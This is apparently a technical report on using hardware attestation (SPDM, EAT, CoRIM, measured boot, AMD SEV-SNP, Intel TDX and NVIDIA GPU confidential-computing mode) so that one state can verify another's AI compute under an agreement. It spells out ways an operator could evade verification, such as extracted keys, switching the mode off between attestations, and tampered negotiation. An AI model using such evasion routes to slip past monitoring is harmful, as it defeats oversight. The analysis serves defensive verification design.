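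A requester can skip stage 4 if it goes on to stage 6, because the GPU's signature in stage 6 also proves that the GPU holds the key.

The first messages are unprotected, so an operator could delete the strong algorithms from the VM's list to make the GPU choose a weak one. But the GPU later signs a hash of the messages it received, and the VM checks the signature against a hash of the messages it sent. If the operator changed the list, the hashes differ and the check fails. This works only if the operator can't forge signatures under the weak algorithm, so the VM should never offer an unsafe algorithm.

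Stage 6 prevents the operator from using a genuine GPU to answer the challenge and the measurement request, then connecting the VM to a different GPU for the work. After the key exchange, only the GPU that signed it can read the VM's traffic. The Trusted Computing Group notes that new AI accelerators support SPDM, and that their encrypted connection ends inside the confidential VM, where the host's operating system can't reach it.

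### Formats for evidence and reference values

A verifier in one country needs a common file format to read evidence from a chip in another, and the role names in RFC 9334 do not provide one. The IETF has since produced a format for both evidence and results. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of claims about a device inside one of two existing kinds of token, the text-based JSON Web Token or the more compact, binary CBOR Web Token. In April 2025 the EAT specification, RFC 9711, became a Proposed Standard, the entry level of the IETF's standards track. It still had that status in May 2026, with some published corrections.

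An EAT needs extra definitions to describe a particular kind of hardware. *EAT DA* (2025), a draft submitted to the IETF, shows how to put SPDM answers in an EAT. Each device gets its own entry, with its measurements, its certificates or both. The draft allows up to 239 measurements and eight certificate slots per device. An entry can also include the negotiation record, which would let a remote verifier check for itself which version and algorithms the VM and the GPU negotiated.

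The Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) is a file format for reference values. In a CoRIM file, a manufacturer lists the approved measurements for each component and can add endorsements. If the manufacturer signs the file, a verifier can automatically load the values for a new firmware release and confirm who issued them.

CoRIM is less settled than the EAT. It has been an IETF draft for several years, and no final version is known as of late 2026. According to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, formats for reference values and endorsements were outside the working group's charter when it developed RFC 9334, which may partly explain the delay.

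Companies already use CoRIM, although it is not yet final. According to *TPM Reference Measurements*, NVIDIA publishes expected values for each software and firmware release in CoMID, the part of CoRIM that describes individual components. It includes only values that stay the same across machines and configurations, so a verifier needs another source for anything that varies. The Trusted Computing Group lists CoRIM among the formats for endorsements in its DICE attestation document, a public review draft dated July 2026. Its *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2026) was in public review at the same time. An agreement signed now would have to name exact versions of several unfinished documents, or two verifiers might interpret the same evidence differently.

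### One exchange from end to end

When the inspecting party checks one GPU and the confidential VM that uses it, the three specifications and the two formats could work together as follows.

1. The inspecting party's verifier sends a nonce to the confidential VM that runs the logging program.
2. The VM opens an SPDM session with the GPU and requests signed measurements, using the verifier's nonce in the request.
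3. The GPU signs the measurements with a key that it derived through DICE and returns them with its certificates.
4. The VM obtains an attestation report on itself from the processor. This report includes the same nonce and a hash of the logging key.
5. The VM puts both sets of evidence into an EAT and sends it abroad. (Proving that the two belong to the same machine takes extra work, which grows with the size of the cluster.)
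6. The verifier follows each certificate chain to a root that it trusts, checks the nonce, compares the measurements with CoRIM files and issues a result.
7. The inspecting party, as relying party, decides whether to accept workload records signed with that logging key.

The verifier's nonce has to reach the GPU in step 2. If the VM chose the nonce instead, the inspecting party could not check for itself that the GPU's response was fresh. The inspecting party also cannot observe the encrypted session between the VM and the GPU, so it has to rely on the VM's measured software to set up the session correctly and reject a GPU that fails attestation. A weakness in the processor's attestation therefore also weakens the GPU's.

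Different kinds of cheating would show up at different steps. Altered GPU firmware produces an unknown measurement in step 6. If the operator tampers with the SPDM negotiation, the signature check fails in step 2 and the VM has no valid GPU evidence to send. But evidence signed with a key extracted from a real GPU passes every step.

### Choices for the two states

Every certificate check in this exchange ends at a public key that the verifier already holds, called a trust anchor. RFC 9334 does not specify which keys to use. If the inspecting party chooses the manufacturer's top-level key, it accepts every chip that the manufacturer has ever certified, including chips at other sites and any that the manufacturer certified dishonestly. It can instead store the keys of individual devices. RFC 9334 says restricting trust in this way is often important, because anyone who holds a device can also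 attack it physically. Its example is an organization that trusts devices on its own premises but not devices that others own. Under an agreement, the inspecting party would have to trust devices on its rival's premises.

A list of 10,000 GPU keys is small enough to manage. The two states could also set up a joint endorser to examine each chip at installation and then certify it. Either method would expose a report signed by an unlisted chip, but would not reveal that someone had extracted a listed chip's key.

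The parties also set the acceptance policy themselves. RFC 9334 describes comparisons a policy can make, such as requiring an exact match, a value within a range or membership in an approved set, but does not say which firmware to approve. It warns that anyone who can change the policy, the endorsements or the reference values can defeat the process. The two states would therefore need rules on who may change them and how the other side learns of a change.

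They also have to decide what should happen after a failed or missing result. Under RFC 9334, a relying party by default treats a device as noncompliant until it has an acceptable result. A bank can apply this rule by refusing a connection. If the inspecting party applied it literally, a broken network cable could make thousands of GPUs appear to violate the treaty. The Trusted Computing Group makes the opposite point, that a verifier achieves nothing if nobody looks at its results. An agreement might give the operator a fixed time to restore contact and allow an inspection if the machines still fail to attest.

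People have to do some of the checking. The Trusted Computing Group's 2026 draft acknowledges that automated checks must end at some point, and that trust beyond that point depends on design reviews, audits of the manufacturing process and physical security. The two states would have to agree on who does this work, and the manufacturer would have to give them access.

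## Measured boot, from first firmware to confidential virtual machine

A server runs several programs in sequence before it can start a logging program, and each can alter the ones that follow. The measurements that a verifier compares with reference values must therefore cover the sequence from its beginning. Engineers protect the sequence with secure boot, which blocks code that lacks an approved signature, and measured boot, which lets any code run but records a hash of it.

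### The boot chain

Gloria Z describes the usual stages on a server.

1. Read-only memory. Code built into the processor runs as soon as the power comes on. It loads the firmware and can check its signature.
2. Firmware. This sets up the memory, finds the attached devices and loads the bootloader.
3. Bootloader. A small program such as GRUB finds the operating system's kernel and loads it.
4. Kernel. The core of the operating system controls all access to the hardware.
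5. Hypervisor. On servers that run virtual machines, this creates them, and each VM starts an operating system of its own.
6. Applications. These include the logging program and the software that runs AI models.

In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and adds the hash to a protected register before handing over control. On an ordinary server, this register is in a TPM. GPUs boot and measure their own firmware separately. Secure boot instead has each stage check the signature on the next one and halt if it is invalid. Under measured boot, a malicious bootloader can't hide its own hash, because the firmware recorded it before the bootloader ran. The bootloader can record a false hash for the kernel, but the verifier will still see that the bootloader is unknown. Nothing measures the first code in read-only memory, so the verifier has to trust it as part of the root of trust.

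Secure boot restricts which software a machine can start, even when nobody is checking, but it gives verifiers in other countries no evidence. On most servers the owner can switch it off or add signing keys. It also accepts an old release with a known flaw unless someone has blocked that release. Measured boot identifies the exact version, but a machine with altered software still starts and works normally. A verifier can detect the change only by requesting the measurements.

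An inspecting party would want both measured boot and secure boot. If the inspected party disconnects a server for a weekend and starts it with software that keeps no log, measured boot leaves a gap in the attestations but no record of what ran. Secure boot could prevent that software from starting, provided the inspected party can't change the approved keys. Measured boot helps check this, because the firmware normally measures the secure boot settings and keys too.

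### One register for the whole chain

A register has room for only one hash, so each new measurement is combined with the value already there:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ measurement)

Engineers call this extending the register. It starts at a fixed value, usually zero, and software can extend it but can't set it to a value of its choice. For three stages with measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃, the final value is

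R₃ = H(H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃)

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, but a toy function shows the effect. It multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. In this example, the firmware's measurement is 214, the bootloader's is 358 and the kernel's is 571.

| Boot | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved software | 214 | 856 | 563 |
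| Altered bootloader (359 instead of 358) | 214 | 857 | 570 |
| Bootloader and kernel in the wrong order | 214 | 069 | 841 |

The toy function is not secure, because after loading the altered bootloader, an attacker could extend the register with 564 instead of the kernel's real measurement and arrive at 563, the approved value. With a secure hash function such as SHA-384, nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that produces the approved value.

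### Replaying the event log

The final value shows whether anything changed but not what changed, so the boot software also keeps an event log, a list of every measurement in order. The log is in ordinary memory, where the inspected party can edit it, so the verifier has to check it against the registers.

1. The verifier checks the signature and nonce on the register values.
2. It starts from zero and extends an imaginary register with each hash in the log.
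3. It compares the result with the signed value. If they match, the log contains every measurement that went into the register, in the right order.
4. It compares each hash in the log with the reference values.

In the toy example, the machine with the altered bootloader has a signed register value of 570. If the inspected party sends the true log, the replay gives 570 and the verifier finds the unknown measurement 359 in step 4. If the inspected party changes that entry to 358, the replay gives 563 instead of 570 and fails in step 3.

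An agreement could treat these two failures differently. An unknown hash may only mean a routine update. A mismatch in step 3 means the log is incomplete or wrong, perhaps because someone edited it or a file was cut short. The inspecting party can then request the log again, since the registers keep their values until they are extended or the machine restarts.

The verifier should also ignore the descriptions in a log unless a hash covers them. An entry labeled "approved kernel" can contain the hash of some other kernel and still replay correctly.

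### A shorter chain for confidential VMs

The processor prevents the server's firmware, bootloader and hypervisor from reading or changing a confidential VM's memory, so the VM does not need measurements of them. But the hypervisor still supplies the VM's initial contents, so the processor has to measure those contents as they are loaded.

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes how firmware on a separate security processor takes the measurement in SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential VMs.

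1. The hypervisor asks the firmware to begin a launch, and the firmware sets a 48-byte launch digest to zero.
2. The hypervisor supplies the VM's initial memory. For each 4 KB page, the firmware updates the digest and then encrypts the page. The update works like the register formula: digest_new = SHA-384(digest_old ‖ SHA-384(contents) ‖ page details). The details include the page's type, access permissions and address inside the VM.
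3. The hypervisor ends the launch. The firmware lets the VM run and adds nothing more to the digest.

A 4 MB firmware image for the VM takes 1,024 updates. The firmware also measures the starting state of each virtual processor, so a VM with 16 virtual processors has a different digest from one with 8, even if both run the same software. The two countries would need a reference value for each configuration they allow.

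For some page types, the firmware uses a zero in place of the contents hash. These include pages that the hypervisor declares unmeasured and the CPUID page, which lists the processor's features for the VM. The digest still covers each page's type and address, so the inspected party can't move the logging program into an unmeasured page without changing the digest. It can put anything in a page that was already unmeasured, so the approved software has to treat those contents as untrusted.

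The firmware checks the CPUID page for unsafe values. According to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, the check protects the VM only if its kernel uses the checked values throughout boot.

The initial memory often contains only the VM's own firmware, which loads the kernel afterwards. According to an AMD guide, validating the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's startup options requires firmware called OVMF. The hypervisor puts hashes of all three in measured memory, so the launch digest covers them indirectly, and OVMF stops the boot if the files don't match the hashes. Secret Network, a blockchain project that offers confidential VMs, extends the same idea to the main file system and the configuration file that lists the applications to run.

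SEV-SNP can also enforce a digest at launch, much as secure boot does. The hypervisor can supply a signed ID block containing the expected digest, and the firmware will not start the VM if the measured digest differs. A joint technical team from the two states could sign these blocks. Since the hypervisor can omit the block, the verifier would have to check that the attestation report contains a hash of the team's public key.

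### Intel's version

Intel's technology, TDX, relies on software called the TDX module. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* explains that the module runs in an isolated processor mode and manages the protected VMs. According to Intel, a loader checks the module's signature and records the module's measurement and security version in hardware registers, so a verifier can learn which module took the VM's measurements. Intel has published the source code of the module and the loader. It also gives instructions for a reproducible build of the loader, so engineers from both states could compile the loader themselves and see whether they get the same file.

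The module hashes the VM's initial contents into a register called MRTD, which is fixed once the launch is complete. Software in the VM can also extend each of four run-time registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, with 48 bytes at a time, according to Linux kernel documentation. The VM's firmware commonly uses some of these for the kernel and its settings, so the verifier has to replay an event log as well as check MRTD.

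SEV-SNP reports have no such registers. A VM can add them by running an emulated TPM at the most privileged of its four internal levels and the operating system at a lower one. The launch digest covers the emulated TPM, and the operating system can extend the TPM's registers but not reset them.

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| What takes the launch measurement | The TDX module, software signed by Intel | Firmware on a separate security processor |
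| Launch measurement | MRTD, 48 bytes | MEASUREMENT, 48 bytes |
| Registers that software can extend later | RTMR0 to RTMR3, 48 bytes each | None in the report |
| Space for a nonce and a logging key's hash | 64 bytes | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes |
| Size of the chip's report | 1,024 or 1,280 bytes | 1,184 bytes |
| Signature | A quoting program signs after checking the chip's report | The firmware signs with VCEK or VLEK |

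With either technology, a 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte hash of the logging key fill the 64 bytes. If an agreement required binding anything else to the report, the items would have to be hashed together first.

### Who signs the result

AMD's firmware signs the first 672 bytes of the report, which contain every field except the signature. It normally uses the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains that the security processor derives this key from a chip-unique secret and the versions of four firmware and microcode components. As with DICE, a new version therefore produces a new key. AMD supplies a certificate for each key, which chains up to AMD's root certificate. The hypervisor sets the reported version, but the firmware rejects any version newer than the one installed.

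The alternative is the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which the operator obtains from an AMD service, according to Linux kernel documentation. AMD issues the VLEK to a cloud company, so its certificate does not identify one chip. An inspecting party counting chips should insist on the VCEK. A field in the report shows which key the firmware used.

TDX needs an extra step because only the machine that produced a report can check it. *Intel TDX Module ABI*, an unofficial guide, describes a report protected by a message authentication code, a kind of checksum that depends on a secret key. Usually, a separate program in an SGX enclave on the same machine checks the report and signs its contents with a key that Intel has certified. The signed result, called a quote, is sent abroad. The quoting program is therefore part of the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware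 and software that must work correctly for the attestation to be true. In February 2026 Intel circulated a draft specification for a TDX module extension that handles quoting.

### When the right digest is not enough

A verifier that checked only the signature and the launch measurement could still accept a bad VM. AMD's report has other fields that can expose the problem.

The attestation report includes the VM's policy, which shows whether the hypervisor may decrypt the VM's memory for debugging. If debugging is allowed, the inspected party can read any secret in the VM, including its logging key, even if the VM's digest is approved.

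The policy also shows whether the VM can have a migration agent, a second VM that helps move it between servers. When an agent imports a VM, the firmware copies the VM's saved state, including its launch digest, and does not measure the contents again. A malicious agent could therefore supply an approved digest for altered software. The verifier should either reject VMs that allow an agent or attest the agent too.

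The operator can replace the security processor's firmware while VMs are running. A VM may have launched under a flawed version that measured it wrongly, even if the current version is sound. The attestation report lists both the version at launch and the current one, and the verifier should check both.

A memory module that misreports its size can make two addresses lead to the same physical location, a flaw numbered CVE-2024-21944. An attacker can tamper with protected memory through the second address, and could then replace a real digest with an approved one. The attestation report now also includes a bit showing that the machine has checked for such overlaps since its last reset and found none. This matters for an agreement because the inspected party buys and installs its own memory modules.

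The hypervisor can also request a report on a VM without the VM's help. The firmware fills the REPORT_DATA field of such a report with zeros, so the hypervisor cannot insert the verifier's nonce or a logging key of its own.

None of these fields would reveal a second VM on the same server. An inspecting party that wants a complete account of the server would also need a measured boot of the host, with evidence from a TPM or similar chip. That brings the server's firmware and hypervisor back into the trusted computing base.

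### Files loaded after boot

Once the kernel is running, it loads many more programs. In 2004 Reiner Sailer and colleagues at IBM published the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which continues the chain of measurements and is now part of Linux. Before the kernel runs a program or loads a library, IMA hashes the file, adds the hash to a list and extends a TPM register with it. It skips files it has already measured unless they have changed. The verifier replays the list just as it replays a boot log. On TDX, software could record the same hashes in a run-time register.

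The replay works as well as it does for the boot stages, but approving the list is much harder. A general-purpose server may load hundreds or thousands of files, and every software update changes some of their hashes. Programs also start in parallel, so their order varies. Ten programs can start in 3,628,800 different orders, each with its own final register value. The two states can't agree on one expected value, so the verifier has to look up every entry separately.

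A verifier can't tell from an unknown hash alone whether it came from a training program or from a harmless script that an administrator just wrote. An approved program can also do something new when it reads a different script or settings file, and IMA records that file only if its rules cover it. Incomplete measurements are a problem for the acceptance policy.

The two states could avoid most of this work by keeping the logging VM small. If it has a fixed, read-only file system and no way to install software, one hash can cover every file in it. Each update would then need one new reference value, which engineers from both sides could examine in advance. The inspected party could no longer patch that VM without notice, but could still run ordinary software elsewhere.

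### Where the claim stops

A valid report with the right measurement shows that a VM with known initial contents started on a certified chip, under known firmware. AMD's launch measurement and Intel's equivalent, MRTD, both stop just before the VM runs its first instruction. Intel also has run-time registers, each of which covers events up to the last time it was extended.

Suppose a VM starts on Monday, and on Wednesday an attacker uses a bug in the approved kernel to change the logging program in memory. Because the attacker loaded no new file, IMA records nothing and Friday's report shows no problem. Spina and colleagues call this the attestation gap, and their draft framework would recheck the running kernel and applications at regular intervals. What approved software may do after launch, even without tampering, is a separate problem.

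An agreement could also require regular restarts, which would remove an attacker's code if it exists only in memory but would not fix the bug that let it in. AMD's firmware gives each VM a random report ID that lasts for the VM's lifetime, so the inspecting party could compare the IDs in two reports to check whether the restart had taken place.

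## Confidential-computing mode on data-center GPUs

A confidential VM protects memory attached to the CPU, but almost all of an AI model's computation runs on GPUs, which have their own memory, firmware and keys. NVIDIA has offered a confidential-computing mode for data-center GPUs since its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In this mode, the GPU blocks the host from its protected memory, encrypts traffic between itself and a confidential VM, and can produce an attestation report.

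NVIDIA has published overviews, patents and part of its driver code, but no full specification of confidential-computing mode. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the design by adding recording code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting calls from its closed software and comparing the results with the patents. Their server had eight H100s, but they could attach only one to a confidential VM. They could not inspect the GPU's closed firmware, so they inferred parts of their account.

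### Why the GPU needs a confidential VM

A GPU can't protect a workload alone, because the model, the data and the GPU programs all start on the CPU side. NVIDIA's driver runs inside the VM, where it sets up the GPU, establishes encryption keys with it and sends it work. In an ordinary VM, the hypervisor could read those keys from the driver's memory and decrypt the traffic. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) therefore specifies an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV, preferably SEV-SNP.

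Gu and colleagues warn that any compromise of the VM also undermines the GPU's protection, and they cite a dozen papers on flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential-computing technologies. The NVIDIA driver also becomes part of the trusted computing base, so the reference values for the logging VM have to cover the driver.

### From power-on to session keys

The H100 has several small processors that start it up and guard it. They bring it into confidential-computing mode in five steps.

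1. Boot processor. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts from fixed code, which checks the signature on the FSP's firmware. Some boards have a separate security chip that checks the same firmware.
2. Control processor. The driver supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU. The FSP checks NVIDIA's signature on the first part of this firmware, and that part checks the rest.
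3. Security processor. A third processor, SEC2, starts. It decrypts and verifies data and commands from the VM.
4. Session. The driver and the GSP open an SPDM session and calculate a shared master secret.
5. Session keys. Both sides derive separate keys from the master secret for different kinds of traffic. The H100 uses 44 of them: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines, which move large amounts of data.

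Like secure boot on a server, the GPU's firmware signature checks stop the inspected party from loading its own firmware, but not from loading a flawed release that NVIDIA has signed.

The session keys protect against someone who taps the link between the CPU and the GPU. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU uses 256-bit AES-GCM, an encryption method that attaches a tag to each message. If anyone alters the message, the tag no longer matches. Both ends also count messages, so they reject a recorded message if someone resends it.

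NVIDIA has given different accounts of which processor handles attestation, naming the FSP in a 2023 talk and SEC2 in its patents. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, who has to trust the whole chip anyway, but engineers from a rival state would have to ask NVIDIA where the signing code runs before they could review it.

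### The register firewall and protected memory

The host normally controls a GPU by reading and writing its registers, small storage locations for settings and status. In confidential-computing mode, a firewall blocks most of this access. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the H100's entire 16 MB register window, four bytes at a time, with the mode off and then on.

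| Result of a read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields with visible values fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042. This is good evidence from outside NVIDIA that the firewall works on a large scale, but it doesn't show that the remaining fields are harmless. NVIDIA leaves some registers open so that operators can manage the GPU, but there is no public documentation of what each one does, and the researchers asked NVIDIA to explain them. A zero can mean either that the firewall hid a register or that no register exists at that address. The scan only read registers, so it gives no direct evidence about which ones the host can still change.

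The same firewall keeps the host out of the protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. Once the GPU's computing units have used this region, they can't access memory outside it. Data leaves through copy engines, which encrypt it.

Inside the region, the data is in plaintext so that the GPU can compute on it. The H100's memory chips share a package with the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to tap the connections between them. Gu and colleagues expect this to be difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Both they and NVIDIA leave sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. That exclusion is harder to justify under an international agreement, because a state with 10,000 GPUs can sacrifice some of them trying to extract a key.

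### What the attestation report contains

NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU, and this key signs the certificate for the attestation key. The GPU derives the attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, much as in DICE.

In the setup that Gu and colleagues studied, the verifier runs inside the confidential VM. An inspecting party would want to repeat the verifier's checks on its own computers.

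1. Collect the certificates. The GPU supplies its attestation certificate and device identity certificate. The driver supplies the other three, called the provisioner, model and root certificates.
2. Check the chain. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false one. It then checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
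3. Check the report. The GPU signs the report with its attestation key. The report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the driver and firmware versions.
4. Fetch the reference values. The verifier uses those version numbers to download the matching manifests from NVIDIA, and checks the signatures on them.
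5. Compare. The verifier compares each measurement with the values that the manifests allow. If any differs, the GPU fails.

The verifier chooses manifests to match the versions in the report, so a pass shows that the GPU has a genuine NVIDIA release, but that release could still be old or have known flaws. The inspecting party therefore needs its own list of acceptable versions.

A GPU can be ready for work without having passed these checks. In full confidential-computing mode, the driver blocks work until a "ready" bit is set. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), either the attestation software or a user can set this bit. The inspecting party should therefore rely on the signed report rather than the GPU's status. If the VM's measured software sets the bit only after a successful check, the VM's own attestation gives some assurance that the check took place.

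### What the report leaves out

The GPU's attestation report identifies its firmware, driver and configuration, but not the model, data or programs running on it. NVIDIA's normal procedure is to attest the GPU before any of these programs run. A GPU serving an approved model and one training that model's successor can return the same 64 measurements.

Evidence about the workload has to come from the confidential VM, which loads the model and sends programs to the GPU. The GPU's attestation report doesn't identify the model, but a workload record can if the logging program hashes the model's weights before they go to the GPU.

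In the full confidential-computing mode, NVIDIA also disables the GPU's performance counters, which measure activity inside the chip and might help a logging program tell training from inference. It does so because an attacker could use the counters to infer secrets. A developer mode makes them available again, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation. An agreement that relied on the counters would need NVIDIA to add a new mode, perhaps one that lets only measured software read them.

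### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues also traced six kinds of traffic between the VM and the GPU. NVIDIA's mode encrypts most of the contents but leaves some surrounding information exposed in memory the host can access.

| Traffic | Protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | Encrypted contents | Information about the command queues, which the host can read and change |
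| Memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted contents | Timing, which can reveal the size of a transfer |
| Reports of GPU memory faults | Encrypted contents | A pointer that changes when a fault occurs |
| Movement of data between CPU and GPU memory by the driver | Mostly encrypted commands and queues | The queue for the channel that sets up the others, although SEC2 checks signatures on its commands |
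| Erasure of GPU memory | Signed commands | The commands themselves, and completion signals that the host can change |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running GPU programs | Not established | Unknown, because the software that handles this traffic is closed |

Leaks of timing and transfer sizes matter to a cloud customer but do little harm under an agreement, because the inspected party runs the host and already knows its own models and data. The inspecting party should care more about the information the host can change. Gu and colleagues think such changes could reorder some commands or cause the GPU to skip or repeat them. The VM would then have a correct record of what it asked the GPU to do, but the GPU might have done something slightly different. The researchers describe this as a partial loss of integrity and do not report using it to change the result of an AI workload. They recommend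 that NVIDIA encrypt the exposed information as well.

The missing evidence about CUDA matters more, because CUDA traffic includes the model weights and the GPU programs. The researchers saw NVIDIA's closed software fetch encryption keys for this traffic, but could not follow the data. In a later performance study, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) moved 8.25 GiB from a newer GPU to the CPU and counted 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB. This suggests that the software does encrypt large transfers, but it does not show how well the software protects the smaller instructions that start each GPU program.

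Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA, and the current software may behave differently. Their H100 had older firmware than the minimum that NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list for the mode. They also saw the design change between driver versions. For example, NVIDIA introduced separate keys for erasing memory. A security review for an agreement would therefore apply only to the versions reviewed, and the two states would need to repeat at least part of it after an update.

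### Switching the mode off

The operator can change a GPU's confidential-computing mode, and the change takes effect when the GPU next resets. The reset also destroys the session keys, and the GPU wipes its protected memory before the host can read it.

An inspected party could turn the mode off for a weekend, run forbidden training, and have the GPUs pass attestation again on Monday. The attestation report describes the GPUs' current firmware and configuration and, as far as its published contents show, includes no history of earlier use. The only evidence would be a gap in the records, as it would be if a server had been disconnected for the weekend.

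An agreement's rules for missed attestations would have to cover such gaps, for example by requiring the operator to announce maintenance in advance. Firmware that prevented operators from turning the mode off would be a stronger remedy, but NVIDIA would have to build it.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

NVIDIA has extended the mode to work with more than one GPU. The H100 software that Gu and colleagues tested supported only one, and papers from 2025 and 2026 sometimes still describe that limit as current.

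For Hopper, NVIDIA added a separate mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns eight GPUs and four switches to one confidential VM. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. NVIDIA says that leaving NVLink unencrypted improves performance. Attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware for NVLink. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur described a protected group of up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but according to the release notes from the same month, each VM could still use only one. Support arrived later, and a user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* confirms that eight B200s work with driver version 590. Asad and Grunseid ran both inference and training on eight B200s with NVLink encryption in 2026.

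NVIDIA says its next generation, Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, with its third version of confidential computing covering all 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reported that the system encrypts every connection among these processors. These are the manufacturer's claims, and the H100 study provides no evidence for or against them.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
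|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Protected region, plaintext inside | Protected region; sources differ on encryption | Protected, according to NVIDIA |
| CPU–GPU traffic | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA |
| GPU–GPU traffic | Not encrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA |
| GPUs protected together | 1, or 8 with Protected PCIe | Up to 8 | 72 in a rack, according to NVIDIA |

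Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt data in memory. Asad and Grunseid write that data stays encrypted there, but they assumed the mode was secure and did not test it. In its release notes, NVIDIA mentions memory encryption for one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the GPU, but not for the B200. An inspecting party should assume that data in the B200's memory is unencrypted until NVIDIA documents that it is encrypted.

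On Hopper and Blackwell, encrypted data still passes through a shared area of CPU memory, because the GPU can't read the VM's private memory. NVIDIA plans to let Blackwell access that memory directly over an encrypted link. The processor, the GPU and their software must all support this, and Asad and Grunseid wrote that this support had not yet shipped for their system. Direct access would remove much of the software that stages data in shared memory, and with it some of the places where NVIDIA might leave information unprotected.

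In the August 2025 release, the eight-GPU Hopper mode and the Blackwell mode could not replace their encryption keys during a session, which was also a problem for long-running jobs. On Hopper, the operator had to restart the VM to get new keys. If that limit still applies, the inspecting party should expect planned breaks in the records.

The same release notes also list firmware for the H800 and the H20, Hopper models that NVIDIA designed for sale in China under US export rules. Both states in an agreement between the US and China might therefore already own GPUs with a confidential-computing mode.

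### Accelerators from other makers

Gu and colleagues call NVIDIA's system the first commercial confidential-computing system for GPUs. Their findings do not apply to accelerators from AMD, Google, Amazon or Huawei, which have different firmware, keys and connections.

AMD's SEV-TIO is a CPU feature that lets a confidential VM admit an attested device and give it access to private memory. The accelerator must also support the same protocol and have its own certified identity, whether AMD or another company makes it.

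Google's attested private AI service runs models on the company's own TPU chips. Amazon said in 2024 that it planned to provide an encrypted connection to its Trainium2 accelerators. Huawei researchers published a design for confidential computing on the company's Ascend chips the same year. None of this shows that a foreign inspector could obtain the equivalent of NVIDIA's signed report from a particular TPU, Trainium or Ascend chip.

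Before covering such chips, the two states would have to establish for each chip model whether every chip has a unique key, which firmware the chip measures, who publishes the reference values and whether the host can bypass the chip's protections. Otherwise, a site with several kinds of accelerator could produce good evidence for its NVIDIA GPUs and none for the rest.

### What the mode costs

The inspected party will want to know how much computing power it loses with protection on. Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, compared runs with protection on and off on one server with eight B200s. They used the same disks and GPUs and changed only the GPU mode and the protection of the VM. NVIDIA published its own test on a server with B300s. The inference rows below give the loss of throughput, and the training rows give the extra time per training step.

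| Workload | Hardware | Cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, 229-billion-parameter model, tuned software | 4 B200s | about 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same model | 8 B200s | 2.8% to 3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same model with short answers (256 tokens) | 8 B200s | 14.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 1 B200 | 34% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
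| Training with 16-bit numbers, 41-billion-parameter model | 8 B200s | 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training with 8-bit numbers, same size of model | 8 B200s | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, 397-billion-parameter model, tuned software | B300 server | 1.0% to 7.5% | NVIDIA |

The two sets of inference figures are compatible, although they come from different models and GPUs. NVIDIA's claim of up to 98% of normal performance is based on its better results. Its largest performance loss was 7.5%, with 128 simultaneous requests and short inputs.

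The GPU computes at almost full speed in this mode. Most of the cost comes from communication. Each time the CPU sends the GPU a piece of work, encryption and the protected command path add about 12 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid express the cost of generating text as

extra time per step ≈ number of submissions per step × 12 µs

In one test, a standard inference program made about 185 submissions per step, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that took 4.5 milliseconds without protection. Throughput fell by about a third. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a long sequence of operations and submitting it all at once.

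Much of the loss in the 34% to 39% row comes instead from the GPU waiting while the standard software copies each new token back to the CPU. Outside confidential-computing mode, the GPU normally continues working during the copy. When a patch moved the copying to a separate thread and the operations were submitted together, the loss on a single GPU fell below 1% in most tests.

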